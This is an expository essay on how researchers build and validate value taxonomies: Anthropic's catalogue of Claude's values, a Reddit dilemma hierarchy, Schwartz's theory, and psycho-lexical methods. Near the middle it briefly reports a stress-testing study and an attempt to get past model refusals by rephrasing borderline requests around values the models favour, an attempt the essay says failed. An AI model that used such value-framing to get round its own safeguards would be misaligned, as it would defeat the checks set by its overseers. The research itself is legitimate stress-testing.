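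The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. With the strict prompt, Claude found no user values in 54.9% of conversations. It found none in 35.7% when a separate task asked it to classify how the assistant responded to the user's values and allowed it to consider values that the user strongly implied.

### One value in several contexts

The catalogue often contains several forms of one value. "Personal autonomy" concerns individual rights, "team autonomy" concerns performance at work, "patient autonomy" concerns decisions about healthcare, and "learner autonomy" concerns a student's development. A coder using Schwartz's ten values would probably put all four under self-direction. That would hide a difference, because a doctor who respects a patient's refusal of treatment is protecting someone else's independence, not pursuing their own.

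To see which values went with which tasks, the team calculated a residual for every combination:

$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E(1-p_v)(1-p_t)}}$$

$O$ is the number of times a value occurred in a task, and $E$ is the number expected if the two were unrelated. $p_v$ is the value's share of all mentions, and $p_t$ is the task's share. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of a million mentions are "historical accuracy" and 2,000 come from discussions of controversial history. By chance, about two mentions would be in both groups. If there are 40, the residual is 26.9. The real residual for this pair was 24.55, far above the 4.33 that the team required for statistical significance.

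The researchers take such results as evidence that Claude's values depend heavily on context. But the label "historical accuracy" already contains the context. If Claude labels a careful reply "historical accuracy" when it is about history and "accuracy" otherwise, the first label will be linked to history even if the assistant is equally careful everywhere. A fairer test would merge the two labels and check whether accuracy is still more common in discussions of history. The finding that "healthy boundaries" is common in relationship advice is more informative, because a conversation about relationships need not mention boundaries.

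### Coverage in both directions

Huang and colleagues looked for equivalents of Schwartz's and Rokeach's values in their catalogue. In the preprint they wrote that all of them "seem to have an equivalent", but they dropped the "seem" in the conference version. For example, they match Schwartz's stimulation with categories including "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor". The match with curiosity is doubtful, because Kiesel and colleagues' scheme puts being curious under self-direction. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they decided what counted as equivalent, or whether anyone checked the matches independently.

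The test is also easy to pass. With 3,307 labels, almost any value will have a loose match, and the model that wrote the labels had already learned the established theories. A matching label may also be very rare, like "dominance", the match for power. The result shows that the pipeline didn't obviously miss any established value, but not that the catalogue covers what people value in their own lives, because the catalogue describes an assistant's replies, and people ask an assistant about only some of their concerns.

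The catalogue also contains many values that are rare in older lists. Practical and epistemic values account for more than half of all mentions, and the researchers found few human frameworks with values such as "logical coherence" or "strategic thinking". There is some overlap, since Rokeach's instrumental values include being logical, capable and helpful, but neither Rokeach nor Schwartz has anything close to "thoroughness" as a separate value.

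That is a gap in the older lists only if clarity and thoroughness are values. In support, Huang and colleagues point out that Schwartz requires values to apply across situations, and that Claude's most common values are also the steadiest across tasks. They measured steadiness by dividing the standard deviation of a value's frequency by its mean. Transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42) had the lowest figures in the catalogue, but even for these the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

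Even a perfectly steady standard wouldn't meet the rest of Schwartz's definition, which requires a goal that serves as a guiding principle. Clarity and thoroughness are usually means of pursuing a value in Schwartz's sense. A doctor may write clearly so that a frightened patient understands, which serves benevolence, and a job applicant may do so to impress an employer, which serves achievement.

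Under the wider definition, qualities such as clarity can be values if the text treats them as important. An assistant that gives up a pleasant phrase to avoid a misunderstanding shows that clarity matters in its reply. If the reply is just easy to read, "clarity" only describes its quality. The extraction prompt doesn't ask Claude to distinguish these cases, so the catalogue's figures combine them.

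### What the 98.8% approval measured

Huang and colleagues report that the extracted values matched human judgment 98.8% of the time. Nobody could read the main sample, so six reviewers checked the method on 80 other conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and approved the output for 79 of them. The researchers give a margin of 3.3 percentage points, which would put the upper limit above 100%. An exact calculation gives a range from about 93% to just under 100%. For users' values, the reviewers approved the output for 75 of the 80 conversations (93.8%).

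Such a check is good at finding wrong labels but much less reliable at finding missing ones. Suppose Claude's advice to the writer of the Lisbon passage expresses six values, and the extractor lists four of them but misses gratitude and honesty between siblings. Its precision is 100% because all four labels are correct, but its recall is only 67% because it missed two of the six values. A reviewer who reads four sensible labels may well approve the list.

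The researchers tried to guard against this by telling reviewers to think of the values they would have named themselves, then check that Claude's output covered them well and that its reasoning inferred neither too much nor too little. But the paper doesn't report any lists that reviewers wrote independently, so readers can't calculate how many values the extractor missed. It is also hard to keep an independent list in mind after seeing a plausible one. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure agreement between reviewers, which they name as a limitation.

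In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had language models debate who was at fault in everyday disputes from Reddit, then used part of Anthropic's catalogue to label the values in the models' arguments. They considered the catalogue's original definition of a value too broad for moral judgment, so they used only 48 of its second-level categories (276 by their count), chosen to suit the disputes. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each argument with up to five of the 48.

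To check the labels, they compared Gemini's choices with other judges' choices for the same arguments. They measured similarity by the Jaccard index, the number of values two lists share divided by the number of different values in both lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of five values score 0.43 if they share three and 0.67 if they share four. Gemini's labels scored 0.53 against a human judge's, 0.55 against GPT-5's and 0.53 against those of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. When Gemini labelled the same arguments again with different random settings, its new labels scored only 0.64 against its earlier ones.

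These figures aren't directly comparable with 98.8%, because the texts and the labelling model were different. But choosing from 48 categories should be easier to reproduce than inventing labels, and the judges still disagreed on one or two values in five. Whether people approve a list is therefore a very different test from whether they would produce the same one. Sachdeva and van Nuenen restrict their conclusions to patterns across all debates. The main pattern, that models invoke more similar values when they agree on who is at fault, also appeared with GPT-5's labels.

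### Claude as a judge of Claude

Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and this study used Claude to identify values in its own replies. Huang and colleagues accept that Claude may be inclined to find "helpful" behaviour, but argue that it may also be more accurate than another model because it may better understand the principles behind the replies. They add that their prompts don't say that the assistant is Claude, though Claude can often tell. This is true of the prompts for extracting values, but the prompt for the subjectivity filter calls the assistant Claude.

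They also rely on their human check, which would probably not catch a slight bias towards "helpfulness", since reviewers would seldom reject the word for an assistant that had just helped someone. Part of the bias may come from the prompt, whose first instruction to Claude is to look for places where the assistant helps users achieve what they value.

Some evidence suggests that the extractor doesn't apply the label everywhere. It found "helpfulness" in 24.0% of conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 10.5% of those with Claude 3 Opus. The difference could come from the tasks, because the two most common tasks in the Opus sample were academic papers (17.2%) and creative writing (15.3%). A more direct test would have another company's model label the same conversations. Privacy would make that difficult for the main sample, but WildChat is public. Huang and colleagues used WildChat only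 for examples and didn't report such a comparison.

The possible bias matters most for their conclusion that Claude generally behaves as intended. They point to the many entries that fit Anthropic's training goals, such as "accessibility" for helpfulness, "child safety" for harmlessness and "historical accuracy" for honesty. If a model trained on the same goals wrote the labels, some of that fit would appear even if Claude's replies met those goals less well.

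### Short labels and near-duplicates

A label of one to four words is easy to count but often hard to interpret. "Authenticity" was the most common value among users, and it came up most in marketing, fiction and career materials, so many of these users probably wanted their text to sound genuine rather than to talk about being true to themselves. Gibbins and Walker found the same problem with Rokeach's list.

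All the labels are also in English, although not all the conversations were. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may underrepresent perspectives from other cultures. A model labeling a value in a Japanese conversation has to use a short English phrase, so a concept without a common English name may end up under the nearest familiar one. They argue that building categories from the data reduces the risk of cultural or ideological bias from a fixed theory. That may be true of the categories, but the wording of the labels still comes from the model.

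The catalogue also counts similar labels as separate values, such as "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision", or "accuracy" and "precision". This inflates the total of 3,307 and lengthens the tail of rare values. It also affects the ranking, because a value that Claude always calls "helpfulness" will rank above an equally common one that it describes in five different ways. The upper levels of the catalogue partly solve this by grouping similar labels, so comparing the 266 groups is safer than comparing single labels.

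The total is also a poor measure of how often Claude repeats a user's values. The team counted a value as mirrored if the same label was applied to both the user and the reply, which happened in 20.1% of the supportive replies to users who expressed a value. This method misses near-synonyms, such as when a user values "precision" and the reply is labeled "accuracy". It also counts cases where a user asks for clarity and receives a clear answer, although Claude may only have followed an instruction.

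*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a short research note by Tim, gives a rough idea of how many duplicates there are. Tim had a language model merge the very similar labels among 3,302 of them, which left 2,940, a reduction of 11%. Tim describes the merging as light, so more aggressive merging would remove more.

### Later uses of the catalogue

Other researchers have reused both the method and its results. The 2026 paper *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* includes an open-ended prompt for finding values in conversations, and the prompt has the same instruction to write two or three sentences of reasoning first.

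Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, including Durmus, made the largest reuse of the catalogue in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They wanted to find gaps and contradictions in the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values from the catalogue and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. One request, for the pair "task adherence" and "business optimization", is for a punchy paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Adding versions that lean towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 requests, which they put to twelve models from four companies.

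A long, detailed list suits this purpose because near-duplicates do little harm beyond wasting some requests, and unusual values lead to situations that people would be unlikely to think of. To compare the twelve models, however, Zhang and colleagues used the catalogue's 26 broad groups so that each had enough examples. Claude 4 Opus named the values that distinguished each model's answer from the others, and a program assigned each value to the group with the closest embedding. Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility", Gemini and Grok "emotional depth", and OpenAI's models "efficiency and resource optimization".

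This comparison has a weakness that the original study didn't have. The 26 groups come from Claude's conversations, and a program that always picks the closest group will assign every value to one of them, including values typical of other models that Claude rarely expresses. The results can therefore show how other models differ from Claude on Claude's categories, but not which categories are missing. Claude was also both a judge and one of the models it judged.

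Tim used the same data to test whether the labels predict anything. Each request served as a contest between two values, and a statistical model gave every value a strength $\theta$ for each language model. The probability that a model favours value A over value B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

before an adjustment for requests that lean towards one side. For "dramatic craft" over "narrative restraint", the difference in strength was 1.73 for GPT-4.1 mini and 7.10 for Grok 4, which correspond to probabilities of 85% and over 99.9%.

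On contests left out of the calculation, the strengths predicted the winner 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The labels therefore help predict how some models behave, though the test requests came from the same collection. The rankings also did better than chance in a small test with longer conversations and twenty pairs of values.

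Tim then tried to predict refusals by rewriting borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly. This didn't make any of the models more willing to comply. Either the rankings don't capture what decides a refusal, or, as Tim suggests, training has given the models something like fixed rules that override their other values in such cases.

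## A value hierarchy built from dilemmas on Reddit

People who ask for advice on Reddit often describe two things they want but can't both have. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) used such posts to build a hierarchy of values, with the method Anthropic had applied to Claude's replies. The four groups at the top look very much like Schwartz's four higher-order groups, although Chen and Choi's team did not start from his theory.

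### One value for each option

The posts come from an existing collection that gives two options for each dilemma, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. Chen and colleagues kept 5,728 posts from four Reddit forums. More than half (3,095) came from r/AskWomenAdvice, 1,760 came from r/CareerAdvice, and the remaining 873 came from r/FriendshipAdvice and r/AskMenAdvice.

They gave GPT-4o each dilemma and asked for the most dominant core value behind each option, in one to four words, with a few sentences of reasoning. For a post about whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, GPT-4o answered "fulfillment" for moving and "stability" for staying. For the Lisbon passage, it might answer "career fulfillment" for going and "family loyalty" for staying. These answers would leave out the debts and the gratitude, because each option gets only one value. The researchers acknowledge that real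 choices usually involve several values.

Two of the researchers checked 800 of the labels, taken from 100 posts in each forum. They accepted a label only if both found it appropriate, and 92% passed. Their kappa was 0.833, which at this acceptance rate means they disagreed on about 2% of the labels. But they read GPT-4o's reasoning along with its answers, so this check, like Anthropic's, shows only that the labels are plausible. They might also have accepted "opportunity" or "independence" as a label for the move to the city.

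### How a formula set the number of groups

GPT-4o produced 2,288 different labels. The researchers grouped them level by level as Anthropic had, with GPT-4o naming the groups. They set the number of groups at each level with a formula from Huang and colleagues:

$$r = \left(\frac{T}{B}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Here $r$ is the number of groups at one level divided by the number at the level below it, $B$ is the number of labels at the bottom, $T$ is the number of groups wanted at the top, and $L$ is the number of levels, including the bottom one. Chen and colleagues chose four levels and four top groups, so the ratio is

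$$\left(\frac{4}{2288}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.12$$

Each level should therefore have about 12% as many groups as the one below it, which gives 276, 33 and 4.

The published hierarchy has the expected 33 and 4 groups at the upper levels, but 175 at the first level instead of 276. The researchers probably merged groups with identical or very similar names, which would have removed more than a third of the first-level groups. They probably calculated the number of groups for every level before merging, because 12% of 175 would have given only 21 groups at the next level. Anthropic's catalogue has a similar shortfall, with 266, 26 and 5 groups where the formula gives about 380, 44 and 5.

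The formula uses only the number of different labels, so the number of groups at each level doesn't depend on how the values naturally group together. If GPT-4o had used 1,000 different labels for the same posts, the levels would have had about 159, 25 and 4 groups.

### What the second check tests

Chen and colleagues then checked the finished hierarchy. Two of them independently assigned a random sample of 458 bottom-level values to the four top groups. They agreed on 423 (a kappa of 0.896), and the hierarchy matched their choice for 96.7% of those, or about 409 values, which is 89% of the sample. The 35 values they disagreed on were presumably the hardest to place.

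This is good evidence that the clustering sorted the values sensibly. It can't show whether four groups are enough, although the researchers also present it as a test of that. They had to pick one of the four, so a value that fitted none of them was still placed in one. Merging two groups also can't lower agreement, because every matching judgment still matches and some disagreements disappear. Three groups would therefore score at least as well as four, and a single group would produce perfect agreement.

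Their stated reasons for choosing four were clear presentation and coverage of all the values, and they report no results for other numbers. *Identifying Structures in Social Conversations in NSCLC Patients* (2016), a study of online conversations about lung cancer, used a more systematic approach. The researchers tried different numbers of groups, from 2 to 30, and calculated a quality ratio for each:

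$$Q_k = \frac{\text{variation between the } k \text{ groups}}{\text{variation within them}}$$

A high ratio means the groups are compact and far apart. Variation within groups tends to shrink as the number of groups grows, so the ratio needs a correction to avoid favouring larger numbers of groups.

Even a corrected ratio shows only that the groups are distinct as embeddings. A stronger test compares taxonomies against something outside them, as *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) does for values in language models. The researchers trained a model in eight ways and measured how the effects spread from one value to others. They then scored several taxonomies on how well their groups matched that pattern, adjusting for the number of groups. Their own four-group taxonomy had the highest overall score, ahead of Anthropic's, but it had an advantage because they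 built it from the same model's representations of values. A comparable test for the Reddit hierarchy would be whether its groups help predict which option people finally chose.

### Why the groups resemble Schwartz's

| Reddit group | What it covers | Schwartz's group | Not in the Reddit description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement & Impact | Competence, mastery, reaching goals | Self-enhancement | Power over people |
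| Benevolence & Connection | Care, commitment, social bonds | Self-transcendence | Protection of nature |
| Security & Stability | Safety, predictability, social norms | Conservation | Religious tradition |
| Exploration & Growth | Autonomy, novelty, personal development | Openness to change | Pleasure |

Chen and colleagues treat the match as a sign that their hierarchy is sound and that everyday dilemmas reflect broader patterns of human motivation. If they are right, the match independently confirms Schwartz's theory, because their evidence comes from decisions people were facing rather than mainly from questionnaires, as his did.

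However, the match is in what the groups contain, while Schwartz's theory is mainly about which values conflict. Dilemmas are well suited to testing that, and the results are mixed. In the career forum, the most common conflict was between stability and growth, which lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. In the friendship forum, it was between security and connection. Conflict between security and commitment was among the five most common in every forum except the career one. Both of these pairs combine conservation with self-transcendence, which are neighbours on the circle.

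This doesn't refute Schwartz's theory. The rankings use raw counts, so a value that appears in many posts will also appear in many conflicts. "Security" in a post about a friend may also mean protecting oneself from being hurt, which differs from Schwartz's concern with a safe and stable society. But if the label does mean something different, the two sets of groups also resemble each other less.

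Schwartz's theory may also have entered the hierarchy through GPT-4o. Three of the four group names contain one of his ten values, and people asking for advice about a friend seldom use words like "benevolence". The description of Exploration & Growth uses two more of his terms, "openness to change" and "self-direction". GPT-4o proposed the names and the researchers edited them, so either could have introduced his vocabulary.

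Language models have clearly learned Schwartz's theory. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including one of Schwartz's. When asked which trait or value each item measures, GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.98. A model could do this from the meaning of the items alone, so a second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers hid the most informative word in each item, and GPT-4o restored it 40% of the time and GPT-5 79% of the time. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), models prompted to hold particular values gave questionnaire answers whose pattern reproduced Schwartz's circle.

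These results show that GPT-4o could have sorted values by Schwartz's theory, but they don't show that it did so here. Models may also have learned some of the pattern from ordinary writing rather than psychology texts, which would partly support the theory. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) reports that a model's internal representations of values were similar within each of Schwartz's four groups. But its representations of security and self-direction were also similar, although the theory treats these values as opposed.

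Anthropic's catalogue is evidence that the model alone doesn't explain the result. Claude was also trained on plenty of psychology, and the method was nearly the same, but the catalogue's top groups were practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values.

The researchers' choice of four groups probably also contributed to the match with Schwartz's theory. Five or seven groups would have matched less neatly, and people who know the theory may find four the most natural number. But choosing the number of groups doesn't determine what they are. The four-group taxonomy of language models' values has one group for completing tasks and another for avoiding harm, and neither corresponds to any of Schwartz's groups.

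All three explanations probably apply. Posts about jobs, partners and friends are full of motives that Schwartz's theory covers well, and the choice of four and the wording of the names made the match look closer than it was. The hierarchy therefore only weakly supports the theory.

Researchers could separate the explanations by rebuilding the hierarchy with one thing changed at a time:

| Change | If the theory fits the dilemmas | If GPT-4o imposed the theory | If the choice of four created the match |
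|---|---|---|---|
| People who don't know the theory label and name the values | Match remains | Match weakens | Match remains |
| The number of top groups varies from two to ten | Match is clearest at four | Match may be clearest at four | Match appears only when someone asks for four |
| The texts are product reviews instead of dilemmas | Match weakens | Match remains | A loose match remains |

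They would also need a better measure of the match than similar names. People who hadn't seen the hierarchy could sort the 2,288 values into Schwartz's four groups, with an option for "none of these". The match could then be measured by how much their sorting overlaps with the clusters.

### Would another run give the same groups?

Chen and colleagues describe one hierarchy and don't report rebuilding it with a different random start or another model. Studies of other model-made taxonomies suggest that a rebuilt hierarchy would probably have the same main themes but different details.

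*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) used a language model to describe how two other models differ in their reasoning, and repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds. The descriptions formed 17 clusters, of which 11 contained descriptions from at least four runs and one came from a single run.

Methods that choose the number of groups themselves can be fairly consistent from run to run in the number they choose. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), three runs on bank customers' questions produced an average of 81 groups, with a standard deviation of 4. Runs on a different collection varied more in how they handled the 1,000 queries that belonged to none of the intended categories. One run put 711 of them into those categories, and another put only 109.

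How much a taxonomy varies between runs also depends on the type of method. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compares two methods of building taxonomies for software engineering. The method that clusters embeddings varied less between runs than the one that relies more on a language model, especially in the taxonomy's structure and size. Chen and colleagues also clustered embeddings, so their groups may be among the more repeatable, though the names and labels still depend on GPT-4o.

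In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o which qualities might have earned Reddit comments their upvotes, then repeated the extraction with Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google. For comments from 2016, GPT-4o listed 63 values and Gemma 3 listed 54, all 54 of which were also on GPT-4o's list.

That is more agreement than two models should produce if they generate labels independently. The prompt included a bank of labels from earlier comments, with an instruction to reuse them where possible. The description of the replication doesn't specify whether Gemma started with an empty bank. If it started with GPT-4o's labels, or if the researchers sorted its answers into the existing groups, the test is only weak evidence that another model would produce the same categories.

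Stability also doesn't prove that the categories are right. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of customer feedback, warns that a repeatable result can preserve a systematic error. In *Agentic Clustering*, researchers also grouped Reddit comments that people had already labelled by emotion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the overlap with the human labels averaged 0.088 and hardly changed between runs. Similarly, if GPT-4o imposes Schwartz's theory on whatever it reads, it will find his four groups every time.

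### Can categories come from the data alone?

Philosophers of science have long argued that observation depends partly on the theories people hold. Norwood Russell Hanson made the case in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) with the example of two astronomers watching the dawn. Tycho Brahe, who believed that the sun moves around the earth, sees the sun rise, while Johannes Kepler, who believed the opposite, sees the earth turn towards it. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made related arguments around the same time. On this view, theory affects what observers notice and what they mean by the words in their reports.

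If that is right, nobody can form value categories purely from texts. Chen and colleagues assumed that a dilemma has two options, that one dominant value motivates each option, and that values with similar embeddings belong together. Decades before Hanson, the physicist Pierre Duhem made the related point that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions. If the Reddit groups had looked nothing like Schwartz's, a defender of the theory could have blamed the embeddings or the number of groups, and the positive result depends on the same assumptions.

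The texts still influence the taxonomy. Brahe and Kepler could still agree on the minute at which the sun appeared. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt and model for every forum, so the posts must explain why growth was prominent in career conflicts and connection in conflicts about friendship. A taxonomy can therefore be more or less bottom-up, and researchers can find out how much an assumption matters by changing it.

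One of those assumptions is the question itself. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2024), in *Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, also studied values on Reddit, but they asked people directly. They surveyed 212 members of 627 communities, who described in their own words what they valued in those communities. The researchers sorted 1,481 responses into nine categories and 29 subcategories. Together with the study of upvotes, this makes three taxonomies from one website:

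| Study | Question | Who answered | Examples of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Which core value motivates this option? | GPT-4o, after reading dilemmas | Security & Stability; Exploration & Growth |
| Weld and colleagues | What do you value in your communities? | 212 Reddit users | Quality of content; trust; size; moderators |
| Goyal and colleagues | Why might this comment have earned upvotes? | GPT-4o, after reading comments | Humour; relatable; concise |

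A preference for small forums with good moderators doesn't clearly fit any of Schwartz's ten values, and humour doesn't clearly fit any of the four Reddit groups. These gaps aren't necessarily faults, since someone deciding whether to leave a partner is unlikely to mention the size of a forum.

The text also limits what each method can find. Goyal and colleagues found values that matched four of the survey's nine categories and 11 of its 29 subcategories. Most of the rest, such as technical features and community size, can't be seen in a single comment.

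*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) criticizes the survey for its limited size and for selection bias, because people chose whether to take part. These are good reasons to distrust any estimate of how common each value is among Reddit users. They matter less for the list of categories, because a concern that some members describe is real even if most don't share it. However, the survey may have missed the concerns of people who didn't respond.

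### Which values the models chose

Chen and colleagues used the hierarchy to study which values language models favour when they give advice. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one option in each dilemma. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged. For each pair of top groups, the researchers calculated how often a model chose one over the other, then averaged each group's results against the other three.

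Benevolence & Connection had the lowest average for all three models. It trailed Exploration & Growth by 12.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 15.9 for DeepSeek and 19.9 for Gemini. Exploration & Growth was not significantly ahead of Achievement & Impact for any of them. The researchers write that the preference for growth over benevolence holds in every forum, but DeepSeek's preference was not statistically significant in the men's forum.

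Questionnaires produce different results. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such studies, reports that models tend to favour benevolence and universalism and to reject power and achievement. The results may differ because models give socially approved answers to questionnaires but choose differently in concrete cases.

Another possible reason is that the options labelled with benevolence were often the worse ones. People tend to ask for advice about friendships that have gone wrong, and GPT-4o may label staying with an unreliable friend "commitment" and leaving "personal growth". A model that recommends leaving then counts as preferring growth to care, even if most people would give the same advice. Researchers would need to know what people choose in the same dilemmas to find out whether the models undervalue care.

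## Value systems built from value words, for people and for language models

Anthropic's catalogue of values in Claude's conversations and the Reddit hierarchy both group values whose names have similar meanings. Psychologists have an older way of building categories from words, which groups values that the same people care about. It starts from the lexical hypothesis that people develop words for whatever matters to them, so a language's vocabulary is a rough inventory of its speakers' concerns. Personality researchers took up this hypothesis in the early twentieth century, and it led to the five broad traits that many personality questionnaires now measure.

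For values, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers collect value words, mostly from dictionaries and thesauruses.
2. They remove synonyms, ambiguous words and words that few people know.
3. People rate how important each remaining word is to them.
4. Factor analysis finds groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together.

The term "lexical approach" can be confusing, because Chen and Ye also use it for counting words from a dictionary based on Schwartz's theory. Researchers who count words this way are looking for values that a theorist has already listed, while those who follow the lexical hypothesis derive the list from the words themselves.

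A dictionary can show that speakers have a concern, but not how much they care about it, since "thrift" and "freedom" get one entry each. It also misses concerns that take a phrase to express. The writer of the Lisbon passage doesn't want to let the family down, and English has no everyday word for that.

### Grouping by meaning and grouping by who agrees

Suppose five people rate three values from 1 (unimportant) to 7 (very important):

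| Person | Change | Adventure | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Change has a correlation of 0.8 with adventure and −0.8 with stability, so factor analysis would put change and adventure at one end of a factor and stability at the other. But clustering embeddings could easily put change and stability in one group and adventure in another, because writers use "change" and "stability" about the same things, such as governments, careers and marriages.

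Schwartz arranges values in a circle and claims that neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict. The evidence for this consists of correlations between importance ratings, which *Social values as arguments* reports for more than 70 nations. Clusters of embeddings contain no information about who holds which values, so they can't confirm or refute his claim.

Factor analysis can group words that have little in common except that the same people like them. Differences in how people use the rating scale can also distort the results. If some people rate everything 6 or 7 and others rate everything 2 or 3, any two values will look positively correlated, even opposites. Researchers often subtract each person's average rating to prevent this, as Boyd and colleagues did with the Schwartz survey.

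### Estonian value words

In *The Structure of Estonian Personal Values*, Aavik and Allik (2002) took 560 value-related words from a dictionary of standard Estonian, cut the list to 78, and asked people to rate themselves on each word. They found six factors, which they named benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization.

Several of these names resemble Schwartz's, but the factors matched his survey only moderately, and each correlated with many of his values rather than just one. The match was better at the top level, where Aavik and Allik found the same two broad dimensions as in Schwartz's higher-order groups. All six factors were also correlated closely enough to form a single overall dimension. This may be because some people care more about values of every kind, or because some people give higher ratings in general.

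Aavik and Allik removed 86% of the words before looking for factors. Some cutting is unavoidable, because few people will rate 560 words carefully. But it weakens the main argument for starting from a dictionary, which is that the researcher doesn't decide in advance what to leave out.

### Dutch, Austrian and Spanish values

In *Values in a Cross-Cultural Triangle* (2016), De Raad and colleagues compared value vocabularies from the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. They wanted to cover what was unique to each country and also find a structure that all three shared. For part of the comparison, they used 139 items common to the three countries, which gave five components:

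| Component | Typical content |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Autonomy, dialogue, individualism |
| Virtue | Sincerity, care, respect |
| Pleasure | Enjoyment, vitality, cheerfulness |
| Spirituality | Religion, chastity, tradition |
| Pride and reputation | Wealth, achievement |

In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), Schwartz responded by pointing out that when a larger joint analysis by the same team distinguished seven components, six of them resembled his own values: power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation. This is fairly good evidence for those six, since nobody had chosen the words to fit his theory.

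Security was missing from the joint analysis. The only word that referred to it directly came 43rd in a component about competence and self-realization. De Raad and colleagues had suggested that Schwartz's list gives security too much weight. Schwartz replied that the absence of security from their results needed explaining, because concern for security overrides other motives when people feel even moderately threatened.

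The method may explain the absence. A factor needs several words whose ratings rise and fall together, so a concern with one common word and a few synonyms is unlikely to form one, especially after researchers have removed the synonyms. Factor analysis of value words therefore more readily finds concerns that many words describe, and these aren't always the concerns people care about most.

De Raad and colleagues also thought that Schwartz's list neglects beauty. Schwartz conceded that it has only one item on the subject, "a world of beauty", which he counts under universalism. But he noted that he had invited researchers in 20 countries to add missing values, and none had mentioned beauty. In the joint analysis, the word "aesthetics" fell into a group about comfort, with "consumption" and "sexuality".

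The shared structure also lost some of what was particular to each country. Separate analyses had found 15 values across the three languages, and for five of these, no single shared component captured even half of the variation between people. Schwartz concluded that the lexical approach still has the problem it was meant to solve, because researchers comparing countries have to use a common set of words and so lose most of each country's own vocabulary.

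He then tested the five components by comparing their rankings of the three countries with those from established measures of culture. Virtue and pleasure each matched one of his own cultural dimensions perfectly, while the other three showed no relationship or the opposite order. But three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect match will occur by chance one time in six. The comparison is too small to count for or against any of the five components.

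Schwartz's main defence was that his theory describes how values are arranged in a circle, and that any list of values can be arranged this way. Speakers of different languages may name different points on the circle, but every value should fit between its neighbours. Other studies give this some support. Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016) found the circle in ratings from an Estonian questionnaire that researchers had developed from value words without using Schwartz's theory. Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko had 593 students in Istanbul rate ten items representing Schwartz's values, along with 23 work and achievement goals developed in Turkey. They also found a circular arrangement.

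The defence is testable only if the order of values is fixed in advance, so that finding security next to stimulation would count against it. De Raad and colleagues had reported that the Dutch and Spanish circles differed from Schwartz's. Schwartz suggested that values may lie on a sphere, which would show a different order from different angles. That may be true, but a theory that allows several orders is harder to refute. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017) answered each of Schwartz's points in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, focusing particularly on how well each approach covers the range of human values.

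### From people to language models

Biedma and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to language models with a system called ValueLex. They gave models instructions such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system". To get more respondents, they varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are. They then treated two values as related if models often listed them together.

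Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, criticize each of these steps. Direct questions invite flattering answers, and random settings don't give models genuinely different priorities. Values that appear in the same list also don't necessarily rise and fall together. A model may list "freedom" and "order" side by side because naming both sounds balanced, much as "shy" and "outgoing" grouped together in the self-descriptions Chung and Pennebaker studied.

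Two of their tests of ValueLex are less convincing. They report that none of its 745 distinct values matched achievement, self-direction or hedonism in meaning, but this depends on their cut-off for embedding similarity. They also assigned the ValueLex words to Schwartz's ten values and found that the relationships between the values mostly contradicted his circle. That counts against ValueLex only if the circle holds for language models, but they argue in the rest of the paper that models need a different value system.

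Their own procedure, which they call GPLA, has five steps:

1. A language model breaks existing model-written answers into short statements that express values. The answers come partly from the advice questions that Ren and colleagues wrote for ValueBench and partly from a collection used in safety research.
2. A second model names the values behind each statement. With the ValueLex words added, this gave 127,407 labels, 1,183 of them distinct.
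3. A program removes near-duplicates and keeps the more frequent word of each pair, which left 123 values.
4. Thirty-three language models answer 123 new questions, one written for each value. A third model judges how far the answers support or oppose every value on the list.
5. Principal component analysis groups the values by their correlations.

Each of the 33 models answered under 21 prompts, and the researchers treated every combination of model and prompt as a separate subject, which made 693 subjects and about 85,000 answers. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, all now several generations old.

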